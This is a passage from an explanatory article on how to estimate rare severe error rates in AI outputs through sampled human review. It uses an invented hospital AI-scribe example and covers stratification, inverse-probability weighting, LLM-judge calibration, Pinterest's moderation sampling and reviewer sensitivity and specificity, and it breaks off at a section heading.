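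The high-risk label might also be uninformative. If the 50 severe errors were spread evenly over all 50,000 notes, the 400/600 split would have a standard error of 0.117 percentage points, larger than that of a simple random sample. The split can also do worse than a simple random sample when reviewers use one sample to measure several kinds of error, because a label that predicts wrong doses may not predict omitted allergies.

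Estimating the rates from a small pilot works badly when errors are rare. In a pilot of 100 notes from each group, the chance of finding no errors would be about 45% for the high-risk notes and about 98% for the others. A group with no errors in the pilot gets an estimated rate of zero, and the formula then assigns it no further reviews. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes this failure in experiments with two groups, where one group can end up with no observations in the main round. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) found that small pilots can make Neyman allocation less precise than an equal split, particularly when outcomes have rare extreme values, as they do with severe errors.

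One fix is to limit how much sampling rates can differ between strata. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each test question ten times. They used the disagreement among its answers to group the questions into five strata and guess how variable each stratum was. They then added 0.75 to every guess. Because the guesses cannot exceed 0.5, no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. Their method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which audits labels in 300 strata, always assigns 40% of the selection probability in proportion to stratum size, so every stratum keeps a chance of being sampled.

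The hospital group doesn't need an accurate guess either. Any split that gives high-risk notes between 200 and 650 of the 1,000 reviews keeps the standard error at or below 0.08 percentage points. The estimate becomes less precise than one from a simple random sample only when high-risk notes get more than about 800 of the reviews.

Published comparisons are less favourable to unequal allocation than this example. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found only modest gains in two applications, even when the true variances were used to set the allocation, and recommends proportional allocation as the default. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also recommend starting with proportional allocation, after grouping outputs with similar automatic scores. They found larger gains from unequal allocation in some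 data sets, but in other cases confident scores led to fewer reviews in groups where human verdicts varied a lot. When they used pilot results to set the allocation and then pooled all the labels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

These studies mostly measured common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. The standard deviation of a yes/no outcome is 0.5 at a rate of 50% and 0.4 at 20%, so the optimal allocation is often close to proportional. In the hospital example, the standard deviation is six times as large for high-risk notes as for the others. The case for moderately oversampling high-risk outputs is therefore stronger when measuring severe errors, provided the organisation has good reason to trust its risk groups.

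### A separate guarantee for every group

Managers may want to know that the error rate is acceptable in each specialty or for each patient language. As with separate clinics, each such claim needs its own full zero-error sample, and stratification does not reduce the size of that sample.

Suppose the 50,000 notes came from ten specialties with 5,000 notes each. To rule out a severe error rate of 0.1% in a single specialty that month, reviewers would have to read about 2,250 of its notes and find no severe errors. All ten specialties would need about 22,500 reviews, compared with about 2,910 for one claim about the whole hospital group. If the claims were about future notes, each specialty would need 2,995 reviews.

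The hospital would need even more reviews if all ten claims have to be true together. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with ten independent samples the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%. To bring this down to 5%, the hospital could require 99.5% confidence for each specialty, which takes 5,296 clean reviews instead of 2,995.

Hait finds a similar penalty when testers compare two AI systems and check the results as they arrive. In a simplified case with J equal groups, keeping a valid interval for every group requires roughly J times as many observations as keeping one for the overall difference. Hospitals should therefore decide in advance which groups need their own valid interval. They can still use the other groupings to improve the overall estimate.

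### An overall bound from several groups

Suppose reviewers read 400 high-risk notes and 600 others and find no severe errors. Applying the rule of three to all 1,000 reviews would give an upper bound of 0.3%, which is too low. At that rate, 150 of the 50,000 notes would have a severe error. If all 150 were among the 45,000 other notes, the 600 reviews of that group would miss all of them about 13% of the time, well above the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

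A valid bound has to allow for the least favourable distribution of errors, which here puts them all among the other notes, because these had a 1.3% chance of review compared with 8% for high-risk notes. With no errors found in the 600 other notes reviewed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600 = 0.5% for that group. Since the group makes up 90% of all notes, the overall bound is 0.45%. Proportional allocation gives every note the same chance of review, so a sample of 1,000 with no errors gives a bound of 0.3%. An organisation that mainly wants a low upper bound should therefore prefer proportional allocation, even though Neyman allocation gives a better estimate.

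When reviewers do find errors, the simplest valid method is to split the 5% risk equally between the two groups. The hospital calculates an exact one-sided bound for each group at 97.5% confidence, multiplies each bound by the group's share of notes and adds the results. The total can be too low only if at least one of the bounds is too low, and the chance of that is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) uses this method, the Bonferroni adjustment, to compare two groups in an experiment. With three errors among the 400 high-risk notes and none among the 600 others, the group bounds are about 2.18% and 0.61%, so the overall bound is 0.1 × 2.18% + 0.9 × 0.61% = 0.77%, about ten times the estimate of 0.075%.

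Health statisticians face the same problem when they combine death rates from different age groups, and they have a method that gives a tighter bound. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, explain that no exact interval is known for such a weighted sum. They recommend the Fay–Feuer method when little is known about the weights. It calculates the upper limit as if there were one more death in the age group where each death counts most. For the three errors in the hospital example, it gives an upper bound of about 0.53%, and for a sample with no errors it gives the same 0.45% as before. The method has performed well in simulations, but nobody has proved that it always reaches 95% coverage.

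### Grouping by the model's stated confidence

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested whether a model's own confidence can define useful strata. They used 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. For each question, the models gave an answer and a probability, from 1 to 100, that it was correct. The researchers sorted the answers into five confidence bands and merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into a neighbour. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could simulate 5,000 audits at each of five label budgets and compare the estimates with the true accuracy.

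Most models were overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and by as much as 59.6 points for others. Overconfidence does not bias the audit, because the audit uses confidence only to group outputs and estimates each group's accuracy from human labels.

On MMLU-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a true accuracy of 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence band got the same number of labels, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true rates. Equal allocation had a larger error because most answers fell into a few bands, so it used many labels on bands that hardly affected the total. It did well in the hospital example only because the small group there contained most of the errors.

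Choi and colleagues counted how often the estimate was off by more than 2.5, 5 or 7.5 percentage points, but did not report how often a 95% interval contained the true accuracy. They compared their counts with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a worst-case limit without any assumption about the error rates. The misses stayed below the limit, but the limit is loose. With 200 labels and proportional allocation, it allows the estimate to be off by five points or more up to 74% of the time, whereas the actual figure is probably about 4%, given a typical error of 2.46 points. The inequality is too loose to be useful for severe errors, because an audit that relied on it to estimate a rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would need about 1.8 million reviews.

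They also describe a two-stage audit that starts with a pilot of ten labels from each band. To avoid an estimated variance of zero, the audit adds half a correct answer and half an incorrect answer to each band's pilot count. The final estimate counts the pilot answers without this adjustment and uses only the second sample to estimate the rest of the band. This keeps the estimate unbiased even though the pilot results determine how the later labels are divided among the bands.

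### Reviewing outputs or calibrating an automated judge

Human labels can also be used to measure the error rates of an automated judge, a second model that marks each output as right or wrong. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers, a share α of incorrect answers and a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is (q − α)/(s − α). When GPT-5.5 judged answers on MMMU-Pro, s was 84.4% and α was 40.2%. The difference is only 44.2 points, so an error of one point in q shifts the estimated accuracy by 2.3 points.

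Choi and colleagues compared this approach with direct review, in which people label a simple random sample of answers. On each benchmark, they tested 56 pairs of models, with one model answering and the other judging. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct review for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. Calibration helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, where direct review needed 1.45 times as many labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of its verdicts were right, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as direct review. About 80% of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

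In the six favourable pairs, using the judge to group outputs lowered the total cost, including the cost of running the judge, once a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across pairs. Expert review of medical or legal documents will often cost more than the lower thresholds. The main obstacle in those fields is how well the judge separates good outputs from bad ones.

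The comparison assumed unlimited automated verdicts and left out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to calibrate the judge. That work is decisive for severe errors. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 randomly chosen notes to find 50 bad ones. Even a judge that caught every severe error and wrongly flagged only 1% of good notes would raise about 500 false alarms a month in the invented hospital group, alongside 50 real errors. By Choi and colleagues' formula, reviewers would have to check about 10,000 good notes to measure that 1% rate accurately enough to match the precision of reviewing 1,000 notes directly.

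## How can review be aimed at risky outputs without distorting the rate?

Reading only the riskiest outputs can make good use of reviewers' limited time, but it leaves them unable to detect errors in the rest. Suppose the invented hospital group has its experts read all 5,000 high-risk notes each month and none of the other 45,000. If they make no mistakes, they find 40 severe errors and can correct every one. But they never see the ten severe errors in the other notes, and if a software update increased those ten to 200, the review would give the same result.

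No later calculation can correct the rate. Each reviewed note represents a number of notes equal to one divided by its probability of review, but notes outside the high-risk group had no chance of being reviewed, so nothing in the sample represents them. The hospital can still focus on risky notes by selecting notes at random, giving every note some chance of review and risky notes a higher one.

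### A test of three ways to choose

Social scientists often have large language models (LLMs) label texts, for instance by political stance, and then run statistical tests on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks with 18 models and compared the conclusions on 2,361 hypotheses with those from human labels. They call it LLM hacking when the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. Even with the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong.

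They also tested whether a limited number of human labels is more useful when assigned to doubtful texts. One method drew texts at random, and a second took the texts on which the model stated the lowest confidence. The third, active sampling, trained a program to predict the model's mistakes and drew texts in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% of the sampling spread evenly over all texts. With the same number of human labels, the three methods produced almost the same share of wrong conclusions.

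How researchers used the labels mattered much more. When they combined human labels with uncorrected LLM labels, 30% to 38% of tests found a difference that the full set of human labels did not show. With just 100 human labels and no LLM labels, about 10% did. Methods that correct for the LLM's mistakes could lower that share to the intended 5%, but they missed many more of the real differences.

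A likely reason for the similar results is that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The tests also measured whether two groups of texts differ, which is a different task from estimating the rate of a rare error. A good risk score could therefore still be useful, but the study shows that a hospital should check a score before relying on it.

### Weighting each finding

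Every output gets a risk score, which predicts how likely it is to contain a severe error. For a visit note, the score might combine the specialty, the number of drugs mentioned and the quality of the recording. The hospital turns the scores into inclusion probabilities that add up to the number of notes it can review. For each note, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the note if the number is below the note's inclusion probability. The sample size varies a little from month to month with this method, but other methods keep it fixed.

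Reviewers judge the selected notes as usual. The estimated number of notes with a severe error is

T̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed notes, πᵢ is the inclusion probability of note i, and yᵢ is 1 if the note contains a severe error and 0 if it does not. Dividing T̂ by the number of all notes gives the error rate. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

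The estimate is right on average because the weights exactly offset the unequal chances. A bad note with an inclusion probability of 2% is missing from 98 samples in 100 and counts as 50 notes in the other two, so on average it counts once. A poor risk score, like badly chosen strata, makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every note has some chance of review. The hospital has to save each probability when it draws the sample, because the scores may change later.

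Suppose the score in the invented hospital group has only two values, and reviewers read 400 of the 5,000 high-risk notes and 600 of the other 45,000. Each high-risk note has an 8% chance of review and a weight of 12.5, while each of the others has a 1.33% chance and a weight of 75. On average, reviewers find 3.2 severe errors among the high-risk notes and 0.13 among the others. Multiplied by their weights, these become 40 and 10, so the estimate averages 50, the true number of severe errors.

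The estimate for a single month can be far from the true total of 50. About 87% of the time, reviewers find no severe error outside the high-risk group, and the estimate averages 40. About 12% of the time, they find exactly one, which adds 75 notes and brings the average estimate to 115.

When one note raises the estimated number of errors from 40 to 115, it is better to keep that note, show the uncertainty and average several months than to drop the note as a freak result. If the hospital dropped such findings every time, its estimate would average 40 and always omit the errors outside the high-risk group. The standard error of a single month's estimate is about 35 notes, and averaging twelve months reduces it to about 10, provided the system stays the same.

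### Why the square root of the risk

The best inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the square root of the predicted error rate. When the computer selects each note independently, the variance of T̂ is the sum of (1/πᵢ − 1) over all notes with a severe error. Nobody knows which notes those are, but if note i has a predicted error rate of pᵢ, the expected variance is

Σ pᵢ (1/πᵢ − 1)

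where the sum now covers all notes. A small increase in πᵢ reduces this sum by pᵢ/πᵢ² times the increase. If that ratio were higher for one note than for another, moving some review probability to the first note would make the estimate more precise. At the best allocation the ratio is therefore the same for every note, so πᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ.

In the invented example, a high-risk note is 36 times as likely as any other to contain a severe error, so it should have six times the chance of review. With 1,000 reviews, this gives the split of 400 and 600 above, which is also the Neyman allocation.

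The table shows the effect of making the chance of review proportional to the predicted error rate itself, so that a note with 36 times the risk is 36 times as likely to be reviewed.

| Chance of review | High-risk notes reviewed | Other notes reviewed | Weights | Severe errors found on average | Standard error (notes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all notes | 100 | 900 | 50 and 50 | 1.0 | about 50 |
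| Proportional to √p | 400 | 600 | 12.5 and 75 | 3.3 | about 35 |
| Proportional to p | 800 | 200 | 6.25 and 225 | 6.4 | about 50 |

Sampling in proportion to risk finds more than six times as many severe errors as equal sampling, but the estimate is no more precise. This equal precision doesn't depend on the chosen numbers, because Σ pᵢ/πᵢ equals (N/n) Σ pᵢ in both cases, where N is the number of notes and n the number of reviews. The hospital gains precision in the high-risk group but loses the same amount through the larger weights on other notes.

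*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for a given number of audits, an output's chance of review should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human verdict, given everything known about the output beforehand. For a yes/no verdict with error probability p, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is almost the same as √p when errors are rare.

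### A minimum chance for every output

The square-root rule assumes that the predicted error rates are correct. If some notes have scores close to zero, the rule gives them almost no chance of review, and a severe error among them will probably go unseen. In the rare month when reviewers do find one, it gets a very large weight. A note with a 1 in 5,000 chance of review would count as 5,000 notes, a tenth of the hospital group's output.

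A minimum inclusion probability limits how much any one finding can affect the estimated rate. If every note has at least a 0.5% chance of being reviewed, no finding can count for more than 200 notes. For 50,000 notes, this minimum uses 250 of the 1,000 reviews, and the hospital can allocate the other 750 as it likes.

The minimum inclusion probability also determines the upper bound on the number of errors when reviewers find none in the sample. As with two strata, the bound has to cover the case where all the errors are among the notes least likely to be reviewed. If there are enough such notes, the bound is about 3 divided by the minimum inclusion probability.

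| Minimum chance of review | Upper bound after a clean sample | As a share of 50,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33% | 225 notes | 0.45% |
| 0.5% | 600 notes | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 notes | 6% |

A higher minimum chance of review also helps catch errors that nobody predicted. Suppose a new template puts 100 severe errors into notes with low risk scores. If each note has a 1.33% chance of review, the month's sample has about a 74% chance of including at least one of the 100. If each note has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 10%.

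### Pinterest's daily estimate

Content moderation has the same problem on a much larger scale. On the image-sharing platform Pinterest, posts that break a given rule may be rare, so a plain random sample contains few of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of all views went to posts that break a particular rule.

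Pinterest already has models that give each post a risk score. The sampling weight for a post with C views and risk score s is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection. The small constant ε gives every viewed post some chance of selection, and a post without a score gets a substitute value, such as the day's median. To sample m posts from a stream of tens of millions, a program generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U)/w, and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. Posts with a higher weight w are more likely to have small results. The program stores only the m smallest results so far, so it never has to hold the full list in memory.

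An LLM then judges whether each selected post breaks the rule, using instructions that policy experts have checked. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure, the LLM must reach a minimum quality on expert-labelled posts, and afterwards people recheck a random part of each day's sample. The LLM's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human moderators' accuracy. The system then divides each post's contribution by the post's selection probability and calculates a 95% interval.

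For three rules, using the risk score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone. As the hospital example shows, these increases don't measure how much more precise the estimate became. If Pinterest's score were a true violation rate, sampling with γ = 1 would find more violations without improving the estimate, and γ = ½ would give the square-root rule.

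Risk scores rarely equal true error rates, so the best exponent depends on the score. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which violating posts had an average score of 0.8 and the others 0.2, although only one post in 200 broke the rule. These scores understate the real difference in risk, so γ = 1 tilts the sample only moderately toward high-scoring posts. Under those assumptions, γ = 1 should need a little over a quarter as many labels as sampling by views to reach the same precision. For a hospital, the safest approach is to calculate the error rate for each range of scores from past reviews, then take the square root of that rate.

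Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each rule. When it compares weekly averages, it can typically detect a change of 5.0% to 6.5% in the share of views that go to violating posts. The hospital group has only 1,000 reviews a month. If its severe errors doubled from 50 to 100, the difference between the two monthly estimates would have a standard error of about 60 notes, which is larger than the increase of 50.

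### What carries over to expert review

A hospital can copy the sampling method almost unchanged, except that it would normally count each note once instead of weighting it by number of views. It can also copy a check that Pinterest runs when it updates the model that produces the risk scores. Pinterest draws samples with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their uncertainty. If they don't, the difference points to a problem other than chance.

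Pinterest calculates its interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. This works when a sample contains many violations, but the interval can be too narrow when there are few. If reviewers found three severe errors among 400 high-risk notes and none among 600 others, this method would put the upper end at about 80 notes, as if the 600 clean reviews left almost no doubt about the other 45,000. For the same findings, the Fay–Feuer upper bound is 0.53%, or about 265 notes.

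Dobi and colleagues also report an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the hospital's 400 and 600 reviews, this is 727, although the estimate is as precise as one from about 2,000 randomly drawn notes. The formula depends only on how unequal the weights are, not on how well the risk score predicts errors. It gives the precision the estimate would have if the score were unrelated to errors, so it is a useful warning when the same sample must also measure a problem the score was not designed to predict.

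The labelling method is much harder to copy. A moderator can usually judge a post by looking at it, whereas a clinician also has to check a visit note against the recording or the chart. At Pinterest, the quality of the labels often affected the daily figure more than chance did, and Dobi and colleagues warn that a larger sample can't fix that.

### Correcting automated grades with a human sample

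A hospital could also have an LLM grade all 50,000 notes and use the expert reviews to correct the result:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ

Here gᵢ is the automated grade, either 0 or 1 or a predicted error rate. The first sum covers all notes and gives the average automated grade. The second covers only the reviewed notes and gives the weighted average of the expert's grade minus the automated grade. If the LLM grades too harshly, this term is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is right on average even with a bad grader, because the hospital chose the inclusion probabilities itself.

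Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews such a design needs. Let n\* be the number needed without the LLM, and let R² be the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the grades explain. In a simple random sample, the number of reviews needed for the same precision is

n = N / (1 + (N/n\* − 1)/(1 − R²))

In one worked example, a study that would need 200 human reviews without an LLM needs only 65 if the LLM grades 2,000 outputs and R² is 0.70. Grading more outputs helps less and less, and the number of human reviews needed never falls below n\*(1 − R²), where n\* is the number needed without an LLM. Here that minimum is 60. A weak grader saves few human reviews. When n\* = 100 and R² = 0.1, increasing the number of LLM-graded outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed from 95 to 92.

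A high R² is hard to reach when errors are rare. Suppose an LLM flags 540 of the invented hospital group's notes, including 40 of the 50 with a severe error. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the good notes, yet R² is 0.06. By Kim's formula, the group would need about 943 expert reviews to match 1,000 without the LLM.

The hospital gets even that small saving only if it first converts the flags into error rates, about 7.4% for a flagged note and 0.02% for any other. If it used the raw flags as grades of 1 and 0, the 500 false alarms would raise the standard error for a sample of 1,000 to about 160 notes, more than three times as large as without the LLM.

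Missed errors limit the reduction in reviews even when there are no false alarms. If the LLM flagged 40 of the 50 bad notes and nothing else, R² would be 0.8 and about 200 reviews would be enough. If it flagged only five of them, R² would be 0.1 and the hospital would need about 900. The second case is plausible because, as Gao and colleagues point out, different LLMs often make highly correlated errors. A grader that accepts the same misheard dose as the scribe does not help estimate how often such errors occur.

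The same flags are much more useful for choosing which notes to review. A flagged note is about 366 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain a severe error, so by the square-root rule it should have about 19 times the chance of review. Reviewers would read 173 of the 540 flagged notes and 827 of the unflagged ones. The standard error would fall from about 50 notes to 26, which would otherwise require a random sample of about 3,500 notes. Almost 90% of the remaining variance would come from the ten errors that the LLM missed.

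Kim also considers sampling unequally, with more human reviews where the LLM is less reliable. In an example with 500 outputs of each of two types, R² is 0.8 for one type and 0.3 for the other. The best plan uses 33 reviews of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Giving every output an equal chance of review would require about 101, so unequal sampling saves about 7%. The largest saving in Kim's comparisons is 12.9%. But these calculations assume that verdicts vary equally within both types. When one group has 36 times the error rate of another, as in the hospital example, unequal sampling can save far more.

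Kim's numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment, and they depend on knowing R² in advance. Kim suggests estimating it in a pilot study and planning with a cautiously low value. For severe errors, a pilot may not help. If the hospital group reviewed 200 notes at random, it would have an 82% chance of finding no severe errors, in which case it couldn't calculate R².

### Learning where to review as results arrive

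Gao and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the chance of review as human verdicts come in. Several LLMs grade each output when it arrives. The method then uses all earlier human verdicts to predict the next verdict and its standard deviation, and sets the chance of review accordingly, never below a fixed minimum. It audits purely at random until it has at least 30 human verdicts. Its intervals remain valid however often the team checks them, so the team can use them to decide when to stop.

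One experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, to measure how often an LLM preferred the same answer as the human voter. The true figure was about 62%. To get an interval ten percentage points wide, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Across the experiments, it typically saved 10% to 25% of the labels.

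Only part of this came from choosing better cases. In a simulation that used the same statistical analysis for every method, selecting outputs using the learned chances of review needed 10.4% fewer labels than random auditing. Reviewing the outputs on which the LLM graders were most uncertain did about as well as random auditing, and reviewing those on which they disagreed did markedly worse. LLMs that make the same mistake don't disagree, so a hospital that sends its experts only disputed notes may miss those mistakes.

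All three real data sets had rates between 52% and 62%, where unequal sampling often gains little. Unequal sampling has more room to help with severe errors, but they would be hard for the method to locate. In the hospital example, the first 30 randomly chosen notes would have about a 3% chance of including a severe error. If none of the 30 had one, the method could treat every verdict as certain and give every note the minimum chance of review. A hospital would do better to start with risk groups based on clinical knowledge and adjust them after months of findings.

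### Generating test cases instead of sampling live ones

Developers can study even rarer failures if they don't have to rely on real use. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school maths problems into nine templates with blanks for names and numbers. Each template has about 100,000 versions, and a program can calculate the right answer to every one, so nobody has to grade the results by hand.

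The failures were concentrated in a few places. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. The method tests the model on a random batch of versions, then draws the next batch more often from versions similar to the ones the model got wrong. After several rounds, it mixes the resulting sampling plan with random sampling, so that every version can still be selected, and weights each failure to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

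For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, this reduced the number of test runs on one template by a factor of 156, the largest gain in the study. For another model and template, the factor rose from 3.7 when the model's final answer was the majority of four attempts to 16.4 when it was the majority of 16, because repeated attempts filter out random slips and leave the systematic failures. The measured failure rates were mostly between 0.1% and 0.01%, which is 99.9% to 99.99% reliability, short of "five nines" (99.999%). Kim and colleagues, who presented the study at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure.

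A hospital can't use this method to measure the error rate of its live notes, because it can't produce 10,000 more real consultations for the same complaint, and no program can calculate the correct note for a real consultation. It could stage scripted consultations, but the error rate it measured would apply only to those. Staged tests can still show what makes the scribe fail, such as two drug names that sound alike, and the hospital can then raise the risk score of real notes that mention either drug.

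## How do reviewers' own mistakes change the result?

So far we have assumed that reviewers notice every severe error they read and never object to a good note. Real reviewers make both mistakes. Reviewer sensitivity is the share of severe errors in reviewed outputs that the reviewer notices. Reviewer specificity is the share of reviewed outputs without a severe error that the reviewer passes.

Suppose reviewers in the invented hospital group read all 50,000 notes from one month, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99.5%.

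| | Severe error | No severe error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports an error | 35 | 250 | 285 |
| Reviewer passes the note | 15 | 49,700 | 49,715 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

The reviewers catch 35 of the 50 bad notes (the sensitivity) and correctly pass 49,700 of the 49,950 good ones (the specificity). They miss 15 bad notes but wrongly flag 250 good ones, so they report 285 bad notes, almost six times the true number.

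### Missed errors weaken a clean result

A reviewer who catches 70% of severe errors and raises no false alarms flags a randomly drawn note with probability 0.7p, where p is the true rate of severe errors. The zero-error formula puts a bound on 0.7p. After 2,995 reviews without a finding, that bound is 0.1%, so p could be as high as 0.1%/0.7, or 0.143%. In 50,000 notes, that is up to 71 severe errors, compared with 50 if the reviewer caught every one.

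To rule out a rate of 0.1% again, the hospital has to read more notes:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.7 × 0.001), or 4,279 reviews

If reviewers catch only half of the errors they see (50% sensitivity), the team would need 5,990 reviews. Extra reviews help only with errors that reviewers have some chance of noticing. If nobody on the team ever questions a plausible but misheard drug name, they will miss it however many outputs they review.

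### False alarms outnumber real findings

A random sample of 1,000 notes from the invented group contains one severe error on average. Reviewers catch 70% of severe errors, so they find 0.7 on average. They also wrongly report 0.5% of the 999 good notes, or about five false alarms. A manager who simply counted reports would put the error rate at 0.57% instead of 0.1%.

Only 35 of the 285 reported notes in the table, or 12%, really contain a severe error. Epidemiologists call this share the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, in which Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity:

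Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless the specificity is almost perfect. In the hospital example, false alarms outnumber missed errors unless the specificity exceeds about 99.97%. False alarms also make a zero-error test useless, since 2,995 reviews would produce about 15 of them even if the AI system made no severe errors.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

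If the hospital knows how often its reviewers are wrong, it can try to work backwards from the reported rate. Let a be the share of reviewed notes that reviewers report. These notes are either bad ones that reviewers caught or good ones that they wrongly reported:

a = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms with p gives a = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp), and therefore

p = (a − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

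This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The same formula corrects the verdicts of an automated judge. In the hospital example, (0.5695% − 0.5%)/0.695 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction can work when the outcome is common. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, describes using an LLM to classify about 4,000 records, of which people checked about 100. The LLM had a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%. The correction raised the estimated share of positive records from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. That was precise enough for Indeed to decide what to build next.

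*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when Se equals 1 − Sp, because the denominator is then zero. Such a reviewer flags good and bad notes at the same rate, so the reports contain no information. The hospital's denominator is 0.695, which is well above zero. The problem is its numerator, which is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

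With 1,000 reviews, chance variation alone can exceed that difference. About half the time, reviewers report five notes or fewer, and the corrected rate is zero or negative. If they report eight, it is 0.43%. The result is also sensitive to the assumed specificity. If that is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, the corrected rate shifts by 0.14 points, more than the true rate itself. Even a test on 5,000 notes known to be good would leave a standard error of 0.1 points in the specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* compares this estimator with Bayesian methods, which can exclude negative rates, but with so few errors their results would depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

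### Confirming every positive

Removing false alarms is better than subtracting an estimate of them. A second reviewer can check every note the first one reported, which adds only about six readings per 1,000. If the second reviewer rejects 95% of the false alarms, their number falls from five to 0.25 and the combined specificity rises to 99.975%.

The second reviewer may also reject some real errors. If they confirm 90% of them, the combined sensitivity falls from 70% to 63%. The second reviewer probably misses a smaller share of errors than the first, because checking one suspect sentence is easier than searching a whole note. But checking only flagged errors leaves the 15 missed errors in the table undetected, because they are in notes that the first reviewer passed. A second reviewer would have to reread about 3,300 passed notes to find one of them.

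### People miss more when errors are rare

Psychologists have found that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that simulated baggage searches. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. One explanation is that people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer too soon.

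Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during routine work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites the study for a miss rate of up to 30%.

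*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. All this research used images, so it may not apply to auditors who compare notes with recordings. Still, the hospital's rate of 0.1% is close to the 0.115% incidence of breast cancer in Australia reported in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, so it would be rash to assume that auditors are immune to this effect.

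If reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, their scores on a training set full of bad notes will overstate their sensitivity in the audit. They may also miss a larger share as the AI system improves, which exaggerates the improvement. Sensitivity can also differ between strata. If reviewers notice 80% of severe errors in high-risk notes but only 50% in the others, the invented group's weighted estimate averages 37 errors instead of 50, and the share of errors in the other notes looks smaller than it is.

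### What clinicians and lawyers overlook

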